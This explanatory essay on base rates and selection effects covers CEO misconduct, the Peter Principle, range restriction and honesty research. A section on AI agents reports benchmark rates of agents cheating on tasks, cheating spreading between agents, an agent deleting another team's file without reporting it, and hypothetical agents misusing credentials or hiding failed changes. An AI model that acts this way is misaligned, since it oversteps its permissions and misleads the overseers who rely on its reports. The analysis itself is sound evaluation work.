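There is much less real data on chief executives. Ewen (2026), in *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*, reports counts by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm attributed 17 exits in the first nine months of 2026 to allegations of professional misconduct, compared with 5 in all of 2025 and 8 in 2024. It linked two more exits in 2026 to allegations of sexual misconduct.

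The increase is too large to plausibly be chance, but it doesn't show that chief executives began to behave worse. Boards may have become more willing to act on misconduct, or to name it as the reason for a departure. Calculating a base rate would also require the number of chief executives whom Challenger follows. Combining Challenger's counts with another source's succession rates would produce a meaningless rate unless both cover the same companies. Business Chief's *Why are CEO Departures Rising at Successful Companies?* gives such rates for 2025, 13 percent in the S&P 500 and 11 percent in the broader Russell 3000, citing the Conference Board, a business research group.

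In an older study, the consultancy PwC counted 89 chief executives forced out in 2018 at the world's 2,500 largest listed companies, and attributed 39 percent of these departures to ethical lapses. That is about 35 people, or 1.4 percent of the chief executives at these companies in a year. If the yearly rate stayed the same, about 8 percent would be forced out for this reason over six years. The #MeToo campaign had made boards unusually alert to misconduct in 2018, so the rate may be lower in an ordinary year.

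Narrowing the comparison group soon leaves too few cases. In 2025, about 15 new S&P 1500 chief executives, 9 percent of the total, came from the finance post. If 1.4 percent left over misconduct each year, a group of 15 would lose one member that way about every five years.

The labels "insider" and "outsider" need checking too. In Spencer Stuart's count, insiders took 77 percent of the new chief executive posts in financial services and 65 percent in consumer companies. The firm classes a company's own board directors as outsiders, since they rarely know the business as deeply as its executives do. Nineteen of the new chief executives came from their company's board. Classing them as outsiders seems right for judging competence, but a director whom colleagues have watched for nine years may belong with the insiders when the question is honesty.

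Removals undercount breaches, because a breach enters the figures only if someone discovers it and the board acts on it and gives it as the reason. Everything-PR's *CEO Departures* (2026) compared 20 announcements of chief executives' departures with the companies' regulatory filings, and 60 percent of the filings added material context that the announcements had left out. The sample is small and the missing context need not be misconduct, but someone who classified departures from press releases alone would get some of them wrong. Recent appointees have also had less time to commit a breach or get caught.

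Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023). When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to expose anything Andersen had missed. Assuming that fraud had been equally common at other companies, the extra fraud found at Andersen's former clients shows how much normally stays hidden. They concluded that only about a third of frauds come to light. If that fraction held for misconduct by chief executives, which nobody has shown, the true rate would be about 4 percent a year rather than 1.4 percent. Other errors could make the 1.4 percent too high, since an allegation can be false and "misconduct" includes affairs that some boards would not regard as a breach.

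### Whether one AI model's record counts for another

AI developers replace their models every few months, so most of the record of the retailer's agent may belong to an earlier version. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, shows how much can change. One of its tests, which has scored 20 models, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

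"Google models" is therefore a nearly useless class for predicting cheating. Cheating rates are more similar among models of the same generation, but they still vary considerably. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 8.0 to 19.5 percent for the Gemini 4 models. It also reports 14.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 4.1 percent (confidence interval 1.2 to 7.8) for its successor, Opus 5.5.

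Other successive versions barely differ. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives figures from its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs for each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, differences that could easily be due to chance. The institute attributes much of the behaviour to training techniques, and not to capability alone, so an earlier version's record should be more informative when the developer has kept the same training methods.

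The formula for k roughly estimates how much weight an earlier version's record deserves. The two Opus scores have a mean of 9.1 percent and a standard deviation of about 7 points. If versions typically differ by that much, k is about 16, so 16 independent runs of a new version would count for as much as everything known about its predecessors. If the true rates of the GPT-5 versions differ by 1.5 points, which is consistent with the data, k is about 490. Two or three versions are far too few to estimate this spread well, but the comparison shows that one developer's old records can deserve thirty times as much weight as another's.

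Models from other developers make an even weaker comparison class. Scores on the tracker range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the average of all 20 is a poor guide to the next model's score. That average might serve as a starting point for a model from an unknown developer. A good score on one trait also doesn't carry over to another. Eastmoney reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places for not cheating.

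The class of past cases has to specify the setting as well as the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A retailer whose agent has worked alone would learn little from that record about how the agent would behave in a team.

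Even the way researchers look for cheating changes the rate they find, so none of the following figures is the general rate at which AI agents cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites earlier audits of cybersecurity tasks that found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. Its own audit of 22 models found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks.

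The retailer will probably learn more from the few scenarios that resemble running live systems than from the average over all 25. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so the retailer can look up how a model behaved in that one. With only a handful of runs, though, it should still give the overall average some weight.

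Cases involving older technologies can help with other parts of the judgement. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour after it installed faulty software on its live systems. Cases like this show how quickly automated systems can do damage and how slowly people may step in. They are almost no help in estimating how often an agent will take a forbidden shortcut, because Knight's software did not look for another way to finish a task when blocked.

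### When no past case resembles the new role

Sometimes the narrow class contains no past cases. The board or company can then divide the role into parts that do have precedents. For example, an agent with access to live systems might run a destructive command against instructions, use a password it was not given, or conceal a failed change. Suppose the yearly chances of these, estimated from the closest cases, are at most 1, 2 and 0.5 percent. The chance that at least one happens in a year is then at most their sum, 3.5 percent, whether or not they are independent.

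That bound covers only the breaches on the list. PocketOS could hardly have listed the misuse of an access token whose powers it didn't know about. Anyone using this method should add an allowance for breaches nobody thought of, and the size of that allowance will be a guess. Some people argue that no precedent helps at all with AI systems far more powerful than any so far.

One can also keep the broad class while admitting that it might be a poor guide. In the earlier example, k was 72 because narrow classes differed by about 2 points. If the new role is so unfamiliar that its true rate could easily be 10 points away from the broad one, k falls to about 2. The first two cases in the new role would then count for as much as all 2,000 old appointments, as long as someone would notice a breach in them.

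## Correcting for how the actor was selected

A base rate describes the typical members of a class, but candidates for promotion are rarely typical. The finance director is being considered partly because her forecasts have been unusually accurate. Someone chosen for an outstanding record will probably do less well afterwards, even if nothing about them changes, because outstanding records are usually partly due to luck and there is no reason to expect the same luck again.

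Suppose a board scores the heads of its divisions on last year's results, and one of them comes out 2 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 98 percent of such managers. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread.) Suppose also that half the variance in scores comes from lasting ability and half from luck. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of ability keeps half the manager's lead:

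0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation of the scores

Ability varies less than the scores do, because the scores also contain luck. The standard deviation of ability is √0.5, or 0.71, times that of the scores. The manager's expected ability is therefore 1/0.71, or about 1.4, standard deviations of ability above average, which is higher than that of 92 percent of managers.

The new role needs different abilities. If ability in the new role correlates at 0.4 with ability in the old one, expected ability in the new role is 0.4 × 1.41, or 0.57 standard deviations above average. That is better than about 71 percent of managers, but this star performer would have a 28 percent chance of being below average in the new role.

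Luck accounts for less of a longer record if it is independent from year to year. The table assumes that the manager is 2 standard deviations ahead of the others on whichever record the board uses.

| Record | Expected ability, old role | Expected ability, new role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| Average of four years | 1.79 | 0.72 |
| So long that luck cancels out | 2.00 | 0.80 |

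Even a perfect measurement of how someone behaved in the old job leaves most of the uncertainty about how they will behave in the new one. The 0.4 is invented, and the right figure depends on the kind of move, including whether the person also changes employer.

### Lazear's model of promotion

In 1969 Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull published a satirical book about the "Peter Principle", the idea that employees rise until they reach a job they can't do. Lazear argued in *The Peter Principle* (2004) that people would do worse after promotion even if firms made perfectly sensible choices about whom to promote.

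In his model, a worker's performance is A + ε₁ before the promotion decision and A + ε₂ after it. A is lasting ability, and the two ε terms are luck, which averages zero and is independent from one period to the next. The firm sees only the total and promotes workers whose first total exceeds a bar, A*. Among the workers it promotes,

average ε₁ > 0, but average ε₂ = 0

Promoted workers have the same ability as before, so their average performance falls by the amount that luck had raised it when they qualified for promotion. Lazear gives the example of a firm that promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row. One worker in eight succeeds, and seven in eight of them fail to do it again.

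The workers who missed promotion had worse luck than average, so their performance should improve afterwards. This prediction helps to distinguish luck from the explanation that people work hard to win a promotion and then relax. If effort alone explained the change, the workers who missed promotion would also relax once the contest was over, and their performance would fall.

A firm that understands this can raise its promotion threshold. In one of Lazear's examples, the harder job suits anyone whose ability is above 2, and ability and luck vary equally. The firm should then promote only workers whose observed performance is at least about 4, because on average half of any lead is luck. If the standard deviation of luck is only a tenth of that of ability, the threshold falls to just over 2. The higher threshold makes the promotions sound, but performance still falls afterward. A worker promoted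 at exactly 4 will perform at 2 on average.

A decline after promotion is therefore weak evidence that the firm chose badly. Lazear adds that firms would demote people more often if most promotions were mistakes. That argument seems less convincing, since executives may be reluctant to reverse their own decisions.

The firm can also wait for a longer record, but then able people spend more of their careers in the wrong job. In Lazear's example, when luck and ability vary equally, waiting an extra period raises expected output over three periods only from 3.000 to 3.004.

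In another version of the model, ε₁ is skill specific to the old job and ε₂ is skill specific to the new one. A superb accountant who stays in accounting stays superb, and performs worse only after moving. Waiting is less useful in this version, because another year of accounting gives no further evidence about the skills that only a chief executive needs.

### Sales workers who became managers

In the simplest version of Lazear's model, the best performer in the old job is still the best candidate for the new one, despite the expected decline. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) found that the best sales workers were not the best candidates for manager. Its data cover 38,843 sales workers, 1,553 of whom became managers, at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011.

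They measured managers by how much their subordinates sold. To avoid giving a manager credit for inheriting a strong team, they compared each subordinate's sales under different managers. They also adjusted for monthly changes that affected the whole firm.

Firms favoured good sellers when choosing whom to promote. A worker with double the sales of an otherwise similar colleague had a monthly chance of promotion about a third above the base rate of 0.23 percent. Being the top seller on a team added another 0.66 percentage points. Yet among 1,039 new managers, those who had sold twice as much before promotion had subordinates who sold 6.1 percent less. That last estimate is imprecise, at the edge of statistical significance.

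The comparison also has a selection problem. A firm might promote a weak seller only if that person showed exceptional talent for management. The weak sellers who were promoted would then do well compared with other new managers, even if good sellers would make better managers across the workforce as a whole.

Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline cases, workers whose promotion depended on their firm happening to promote many people that month. How these workers performed as managers shows the lowest standard the firm would accept. Those from the top third of sellers did much worse than those from the bottom third, and the middle third fell in between. The margins of error are wide, but differences this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. Firms seem to have accepted weaker prospective managers if they sold well, which regression to the mean alone would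 not explain.

The researchers also estimated that subordinates' sales would be about 30 percent higher if firms promoted whichever member of each team had the best predicted results as a manager. By the same estimate, the firms' actual choices were slightly worse than picking a teammate at random.

Benson and colleagues warn against concluding that the firms were mistaken. The prospect of promotion encourages people to sell. When a firm promoted someone over a teammate who had sold more, that teammate was 23 percentage points less likely to be at the firm a year later. Sales figures are also harder to manipulate than most measures, and using them protects a firm from accusations of favouritism. The 30 percent estimate leaves out any loss of motivation, so it is better read as the minimum these benefits must be worth if the firms were choosing well. Firms put less weight on sales where managers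 ran larger teams, which suggests they understood the trade-off.

How widely workers shared credit for sales looked like a more useful part of the record. Those who shared it with more colleagues were less likely to win promotion but seemed to make better managers, although this result weakened in the borderline comparison. A board could give more weight to how the finance director ran her department than to the accuracy of her forecasts. These results concern competence, though, and the study did not measure honesty.

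### When the very best record is a worse sign

In the cases so far, a higher score has always meant higher expected ability, though the difference in ability is smaller than the difference in scores suggests. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that when some people's results depend much more on luck than others' do, the very best performers can be less able, on average, than those just below them.

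Suppose nine in ten division heads work in steady markets, where the standard deviation of luck is half that of ability. The rest work in volatile markets, where the standard deviation of luck is three times that of ability. Average ability is the same in both groups, and the board can't tell which group a division head belongs to. The table gives scores and ability in standard deviations of ability.

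| Score | Chance the market is volatile | Expected ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.41 |
| 2.5 | 26% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.64 |
| 5 | more than 99% | 0.51 |

A score of 4 is almost impossible in a steady market, so it is mostly evidence that the manager works in a volatile one, where scores mean little. The board would do better to choose someone who scored 2.5. If it knew which market each manager worked in, it could discount each score separately and the reversal would disappear.

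Something similar happens if the second group consists of people who falsify their results. In 1999 *CFO Magazine* gave an excellence award to Andrew Fastow, the finance chief of the energy company Enron, who later went to prison for his part in its accounting fraud. Most people with excellent results haven't faked them, but a board should check results most carefully when honest work is very unlikely to have produced them.

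### Failures that drop out of view

Records are also easier to find for people who are still in their posts. Suppose 100 people become finance directors, 20 of them untrustworthy, and each year oversight exposes and removes one in ten of the untrustworthy who remain. After eight years, about 11 of the 20 have gone. Someone who studied only the serving directors would find no known breaches and might conclude that finance directors hardly ever commit them. The way to correct this is to start with everyone appointed eight years ago and find out what happened to each.

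In this example, the survivors are more trustworthy than the original group. The untrustworthy now make up about 10 percent instead of 20, so the odds that a survivor is trustworthy have risen from 4 to 1 to about 9 to 1. But a board can easily count this improvement twice, because the finance director's survival and her eight clean years are the same evidence. If the board takes its base rate from people who have lasted eight years and then adds her clean record as fresh evidence, it will arrive at odds of about 22 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

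*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that the average skill of survivors can rise in early rounds of selection and fall in later ones, even in a model where performance is just skill plus noise. This can happen if luck tends to last and is occasionally very large, as it might be for an executive who took over a division just before a long boom. Early rounds mostly remove unskilled people, but later rounds also remove skilled people with ordinary luck, so more of the survivors are people lucky enough to have survived at almost any skill level.

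### Traits that seem not to matter

Selection can also hide the value of the very trait that people were selected for. Suppose a bank gives applicants an integrity test, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later conduct. The bank hires only the top tenth. Everyone it hires has a high score, so the small differences that remain among them predict little. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants, then the correlation among those hired is

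r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For the top tenth of a bell curve, u is 0.41, so the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.23. A manager who looked only at employees might decide that the test was nearly useless and drop it, and the bank would then start hiring the kind of applicants it used to reject for low scores. The bank can also reverse the formula to estimate the original correlation from the one it observes. This requires the rejected applicants' scores, and the estimate is only approximate if the bank also chose on other grounds.

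Selecting on two qualities together can even create a relationship between them that didn't exist before. Suppose competence and honesty are unrelated among candidates, and boards appoint the 10% with the highest combined scores. The two qualities will have a correlation of about −0.7 among those appointed, because anyone weak in one had to be strong in the other. A director who knows many chief executives could come to believe that the more competent ones tend to be less honest, when the pattern comes entirely from how boards choose.

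### Who seeks power

Candidates select themselves by applying, before anyone chooses among them. Suppose 20 percent of the people eligible for a post are untrustworthy, and they are twice as likely to apply as the others. A third of the applicants will then be untrustworthy. Applying is therefore evidence against trustworthiness, with a likelihood ratio of one half, and it lowers the odds that a person is trustworthy from 4:1 to 2:1.

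It is hard to study whether power attracts dishonest people, because few of them admit to being dishonest. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tested this in India with dice. Their 2014 draft describes how 669 final-year students in Bangalore each rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, earning more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about 34 percent reported totals that an honest person would reach at most one time in a hundred. Students who cheated were 6.3 percent more likely to want a government job.

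The researchers gave the dice task to 165 government nurses to test whether cheating for small sums is related to abusing an office. Inspectors had been checking the nurses' attendance at random for about two years. Nurses with above-median dice totals were 7.1 percent more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. The difference is modest, but it links behavior in the game to misconduct in a real job.

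According to The Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013), Wang cautioned that the results do not necessarily apply outside India. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse pattern in Denmark, which has some of the lowest corruption in the world. Honest students there were the ones drawn to government.

Their 862 participants studied law, economics or political science at the University of Copenhagen. Each thought of a number, saw the result of a die roll on screen, and then reported which number they had thought of, winning money for a match. They did this 40 times. An honest player matches one time in six, so Barfort and colleagues estimated each student's rate of cheating as

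6/5 × (share of matches reported − 1/6)

A student who reported 20 matches out of 40 would have an estimated cheating rate of 40 percent. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 percent of the time on average, and the others 46 percent.

Money seems to explain part of the difference between the countries. The Danish students who cheated more also cared more about pay and gave less to charity, and Danish government jobs pay less than private ones. Allowing for these two motives reduced the gap in cheating by 30 percent. When students chose between jobs at hypothetical wages, higher government pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. Hanna and Wang suggest that in India, the chance of corrupt income may make government work more attractive to dishonest people. They also found that hiring the most able applicants would neither reduce nor worsen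 the problem.

Both studies asked students which jobs they wanted, and neither followed them into office. In the Danish study, fewer than a third of the students invited took part. An earlier experiment with 60 students in Indonesia found no link between corrupt choices in a game and wanting a government job. So there is little support for a general rule that power attracts dishonest people. A board would do better to ask what the post offers a dishonest person that other jobs don't, such as control over contracts that nobody else reviews. It can also consider whether the finance director sought the promotion or the board approached her, although a candidate who knows that boards like reluctance can pretend to be reluctant.

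### Choosing and training AI models on test scores

Developers and customers choose among AI agents by their test scores, and the winner's score is then too good for the same reason as a promoted worker's. Suppose the retailer tests each of 20 versions of a coding agent on 100 tasks that offer a forbidden shortcut, and picks the version that takes the shortcut least often. If every version really takes it 5 percent of the time, the winner's measured rate will average 1.4 percent. If the retailer tests the winner again on 100 new tasks, its measured rate will average 5 percent.

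This also undermines the rule of three. An agent with a true shortcut rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 occasions without taking a shortcut. With 20 such agents, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. To be 95 percent confident after picking an agent with a clean record out of 20, the retailer has to raise its upper bound on that agent's shortcut rate from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

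Buyers often can't make this correction, because they don't know how many versions the developer tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the paper. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high by, on average, about two standard deviations of the measurement error.

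Choosing by score does less harm when tests are large and the candidates really differ. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new versions of two image-recognition tests that researchers had used for years to choose between methods. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one test and 11 to 14 on the other, but the models that had done best on the old tests generally did best on the new ones. Recht's team attributed the falls to slightly harder images rather than overuse of the old tests. Those tests contained thousands of images, whereas a test for rare breaches may record only a handful of failures, so luck can affect its results much more.

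Training an agent on a test can make its score more misleading than selecting the agent by that score would. Suppose an agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 40 out of 1,000 kinds of situation. A developer tests 100 of these kinds, finds 4 failures, and trains the agent until it passes all 100. If the training changes nothing else, the measured failure rate falls from 4 percent to zero, while the rate in the 900 untested kinds stays at 4 percent. The agent may well learn something more general, but the developer can't tell from its score on the original 100.

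A developer can find out by setting aside some tests that it doesn't use to train or choose models. Once the developer changes the model because of a bad result, the next score on the same tests is no longer independent evidence. Range restriction also makes such tests hard to assess. If a developer releases only models that pass nearly all its safety tests, the scores of released models will barely predict which of them cause trouble, even if the tests kept much worse models from reaching customers.

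The retailer chose its agent before the six months of reviewed coding, so any luck in the original trial did not inflate the results from those months. But the retailer is considering live access only because those months went well. Other companies may have had a worse six months with the same model, and their logs are also evidence about the retailer's agent.

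## Checking how well human records carry over to a different job

The correlation of 0.4 between ability in the old and new roles was only an assumption. A board is unlikely to find a measured figure for finance directors who become chief executives. It can still learn from studies of people who took their skills to a new employer, because these show how much of a good record depends on where someone earned it.

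### Star analysts and heart surgeons

Stock analysts at investment banks study companies and publish forecasts. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American banks from 1988 to 1996 and found that their performance fell sharply when another company hired them, although they could presumably do the same work as well at one bank as at another. Analysts counted as stars if *Institutional Investor*, a magazine that polls professional investors, ranked them among the best at covering an industry.

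A later paper, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda's *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), reports that the decline began immediately and lasted at least five years. It was steepest for analysts who moved to less capable banks and for those who moved alone. It lasted only two years for analysts who moved between equally capable banks. Analysts who moved to a more capable bank or brought teammates showed no significant decline.

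Regression to the mean can't easily explain why some stars declined after moving and others didn't, but selection might, because the analysts did not move at random. A weak bank may only be able to hire stars who are past their best, while a strong bank can pick those who are still improving. Investors also vote for analysts whose work they see, so an analyst who moves to a bank with a smaller sales force could lose votes even if the forecasts are no worse.

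CBS News' *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, a summary of the 2004 article, puts the fall in performance after a move at up to 20 percent. It attributes 30 percent of a star's performance to the individual and 70 percent to the firm. Both figures can be right only if the new bank replaces most of what the old one supplied, so the 70 percent is a poor guide to how much a particular person would lose by moving.

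Another weakness of studies of job changes is that people also gain experience as time passes. Huckman and Pisano avoided this problem in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003) by studying heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals during the same few months. Their data cover more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital.

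Since some surgeons treat sicker patients, the researchers measured quality with an adjusted death rate:

adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × state average

If 4 percent of a surgeon's patients die when 5 percent were expected to, given their condition, and the state average is 3 percent, the surgeon's adjusted death rate is 2.4 percent (4/5 of 3 percent). One surgeon, chosen as a stark example, lost 0.7 percent of patients at one hospital and 6.8 percent at another. After adjustment, the rates still differed fivefold.

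The second hospital might have been worse for everyone, so the main analysis adjusted for the quality of both surgeon and hospital. Surgeons who operated more often at a hospital in one quarter had lower patient death rates there in the next. An increase of one standard deviation in operations was associated with a death rate 0.34 percentage points lower (the typical predicted rate was 1.8 percent). The same increase in operations at other hospitals made almost no difference.

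A bypass operation also needs an anaesthetist, nurses and technicians, most of whom work for only one hospital. A surgeon may do better with a familiar team, or a busy surgeon may have enough influence to get the best team. The published version of *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) offers preliminary evidence for familiarity. Surgeons could also have sent easier patients to the hospital they used most, in ways the adjustment missed.

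Surgical skill may still carry over between hospitals, even though the benefit of recent practice did not. A surgeon's adjusted death rate across all hospitals strongly predicted the surgeon's results at a given hospital in the next quarter, although the overall rate included patients from that hospital.

Relationships matter in other occupations too. Raffiee and Byun (2020), in *Revisiting the Portability of Performance Paradox*, found that American lobbyists also did worse after changing firms. The decline was smaller and shorter for lobbyists who kept their working relationships or had skills that complemented the new firm's. Having skills similar to the firm's did not help. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* suggests that hair stylists and restaurant chefs can move more freely because their customers may follow them.

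The finance director has an advantage over most of these people because she would stay with colleagues and systems she knows, but her job would change.

### Chief executives who have done the job before

A board could instead hire someone who has already been a chief executive elsewhere. In *Experience Matters?*, Hamori and Koyuncu (2015) examined the 501 people who led S&P 500 companies in 2005. About a fifth had previously been chief executive of another company. The researchers measured performance by return on assets and return on sales, relative to the industry, over the three years after each appointment.

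The experienced chief executives did worse than first-timers by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant. The gap was more than half a standard deviation for those whose previous company was of similar size, but that group had only about 30 people. Those who had run a company of a different size did not differ significantly from first-timers.

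Hamori and Koyuncu checked whether the gap arose because companies in trouble were more likely to hire experienced chief executives, or because most of those executives came from outside. Neither explained it. They conclude that old habits get in the way. A chief executive repeats what worked at the last company, and a superficial resemblance between the two companies makes it harder to notice that the old approach no longer fits. This is plausible, but the study measured financial results and did not observe anyone's habits.

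Bragaw and Misangyi (2015), in *The Value of CEO Mobility*, studied shareholder returns after 654 CEO appointments made between 2001 and 2004. They found no significant difference in returns between appointees who had been chief executives elsewhere and those who had not. However, each extra month of that experience was associated with a return about 0.2 percentage points lower in the third year, which would be roughly 12 points for five years' experience.

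The penalty roughly disappeared for people who had led companies in fast-changing industries. It also seemed smaller for those whose previous company was publicly traded, although that evidence is weaker. Skill in dealing with shareholders may carry over to the new job, while habits suited to a company of a certain size may not. If so, a board can't rely only on whether a candidate has done a similar job.

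None of these comparisons shows what would happen if a board appointed people at random. Suppose experience adds 1 point to a chief executive's performance, but boards believe it adds 3 and appoint anyone they expect to score at least 10. The weakest first-timer they accept has a talent of 10 and scores 10. The weakest experienced candidate they accept has a talent of 7 and scores 8. Experienced appointees can then do worse on average even though experience helps everyone who has it.

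Dismissals could have a similar effect. Hamori and Koyuncu's sample contains only people still in office in 2005. Bragaw and Misangyi cite evidence that, in the first couple of years, boards are 70 percent less likely to dismiss an experienced chief executive than a first-timer. If so, the sample would be missing more weak first-timers than weak experienced chief executives. Hamori and Koyuncu found no performance difference between longer-serving and more recent appointees, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

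### Counting years

For ordinary jobs, the best evidence comes from *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), which pooled results from 81 samples of workers. Across 44 of those samples, covering 11,785 people, the amount, length or type of experience that people had before joining an employer correlated with later job performance at only 0.06. If experience and performance both follow a bell curve, the more experienced of two workers will perform better about 52 percent of the time.

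Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started the job. In a summary for employers, Van Iddekinge suggests that they may want to rethink screening applicants by experience. But the pooled studies mostly measured how much experience people had, not how well they had performed. They are a reason for the board to give little weight to the finance director's eight years of experience alone, but not to ignore how accurate her forecasts were in those years.

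### Is honesty the same everywhere?

Honesty might seem to carry over more easily than skill, since it doesn't depend on a good team or familiar equipment. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this on thousands of American schoolchildren in *Studies in Deceit*. They gave each child several chances to cheat, lie or steal when it seemed no one would find out. In one test they collected the children's papers, secretly recorded the answers, and returned the papers with a key for the children to mark their own. They could then see which answers a child had changed.

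Different kinds of dishonesty correlated only weakly with each other, at a little above 0.2 on average, so a child who changed answers on a test might well not keep money that belonged to someone else. Behaviour in the same situation was much more consistent. Copying from an answer key on one test correlated at close to 0.8 with copying on a similar test about six months later.

Time magazine reported on an early series of May's tests, with 245 pupils at a Manhattan school. Three percent cheated even when teachers watched so closely that cheating was practically impossible. The good conduct of the other 97 percent was therefore weak evidence of what they would do once the teachers left.

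Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed such findings for many traits. Mischel concluded that behaviour in one situation rarely correlated above about 0.3 with behaviour in a different one, and that psychologists had greatly overestimated how well broad traits predict conduct. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act, like a single exam question, is a poor measurement. He found that people's behaviour and feelings were far more stable when averaged over many days than when measured on single days.

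If any two occasions correlate at r, the average of k occasions correlates with the average of k new ones at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and with a single new occasion at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

The table uses r = 0.2.

| Occasions in the record | Correlation with the average of as many new occasions | Correlation with one new occasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
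| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

Mischel and Epstein could therefore both be right. A person's behavior on fifty past occasions predicts their average behavior over the next fifty very well, but no record, however long, correlates above 0.45 with behavior on a single occasion. So a long record can help a board judge whether its chief executive will usually be candid, but it helps much less in judging whether she would conceal one disastrous loss.

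Epstein's argument also holds only if the new occasions are of the same kinds as the old ones. Averaging a child's behaviour over fifty written tests would give an excellent measure of how much that child cheats on written tests, but it could still be a poor guide to whether the child steals money.

Most personality researchers now accept that a person's behaviour varies widely around a stable average. In 2001 William Fleeson published studies in which people reported how they were behaving several times a day for two or three weeks. Each person's behaviour varied widely from hour to hour, but their averages hardly changed from one week to the next. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda found that this variation follows a pattern. At a summer camp, one child might regularly become aggressive when other children teased him but not when an adult told him off, while another child did the reverse. A board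 that sorted the finance director's record by type of situation might find a similar pattern, for example that she was completely candid about costs but much less so about the failures of people she had hired.

There is also decent evidence for a general trait of honesty. In 2018, Daniel Heck and colleagues reanalysed 16 experiments in which 5,002 participants could earn money by lying about a result only they could see. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire measure of honesty-humility had roughly half the odds of cheating. The questionnaire asked about conduct in everyday life, so people's reports of that conduct predicted, to some extent, how they behaved in an unfamiliar game. But the sums were small, and a candidate for chief executive has an incentive to give answers that suggest honesty.

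### Why a bad record can be more informative

The clearest evidence that past misconduct predicts future misconduct comes from American financial advisers, whose disciplinary histories are public. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the records of about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. Regulators list 23 types of disclosure, some of them harmless, so Egan and colleagues count only six as misconduct, including criminal convictions and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour.

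About 7.3 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and 0.6 percent had new misconduct recorded in a given year. Those with a previous offence were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, even compared with others at the same firm, in the same county and year. Of the registered advisers with a record, 27 percent had offended more than once, compared with about 2 percent if misconduct were random.

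These figures also allow a rough estimate of what a clean record is worth. The risk for advisers with a record and the risk for those without one must average out to the overall risk:

7.3% × 3.0% + 92.7% × (risk with a clean record) = 0.6%

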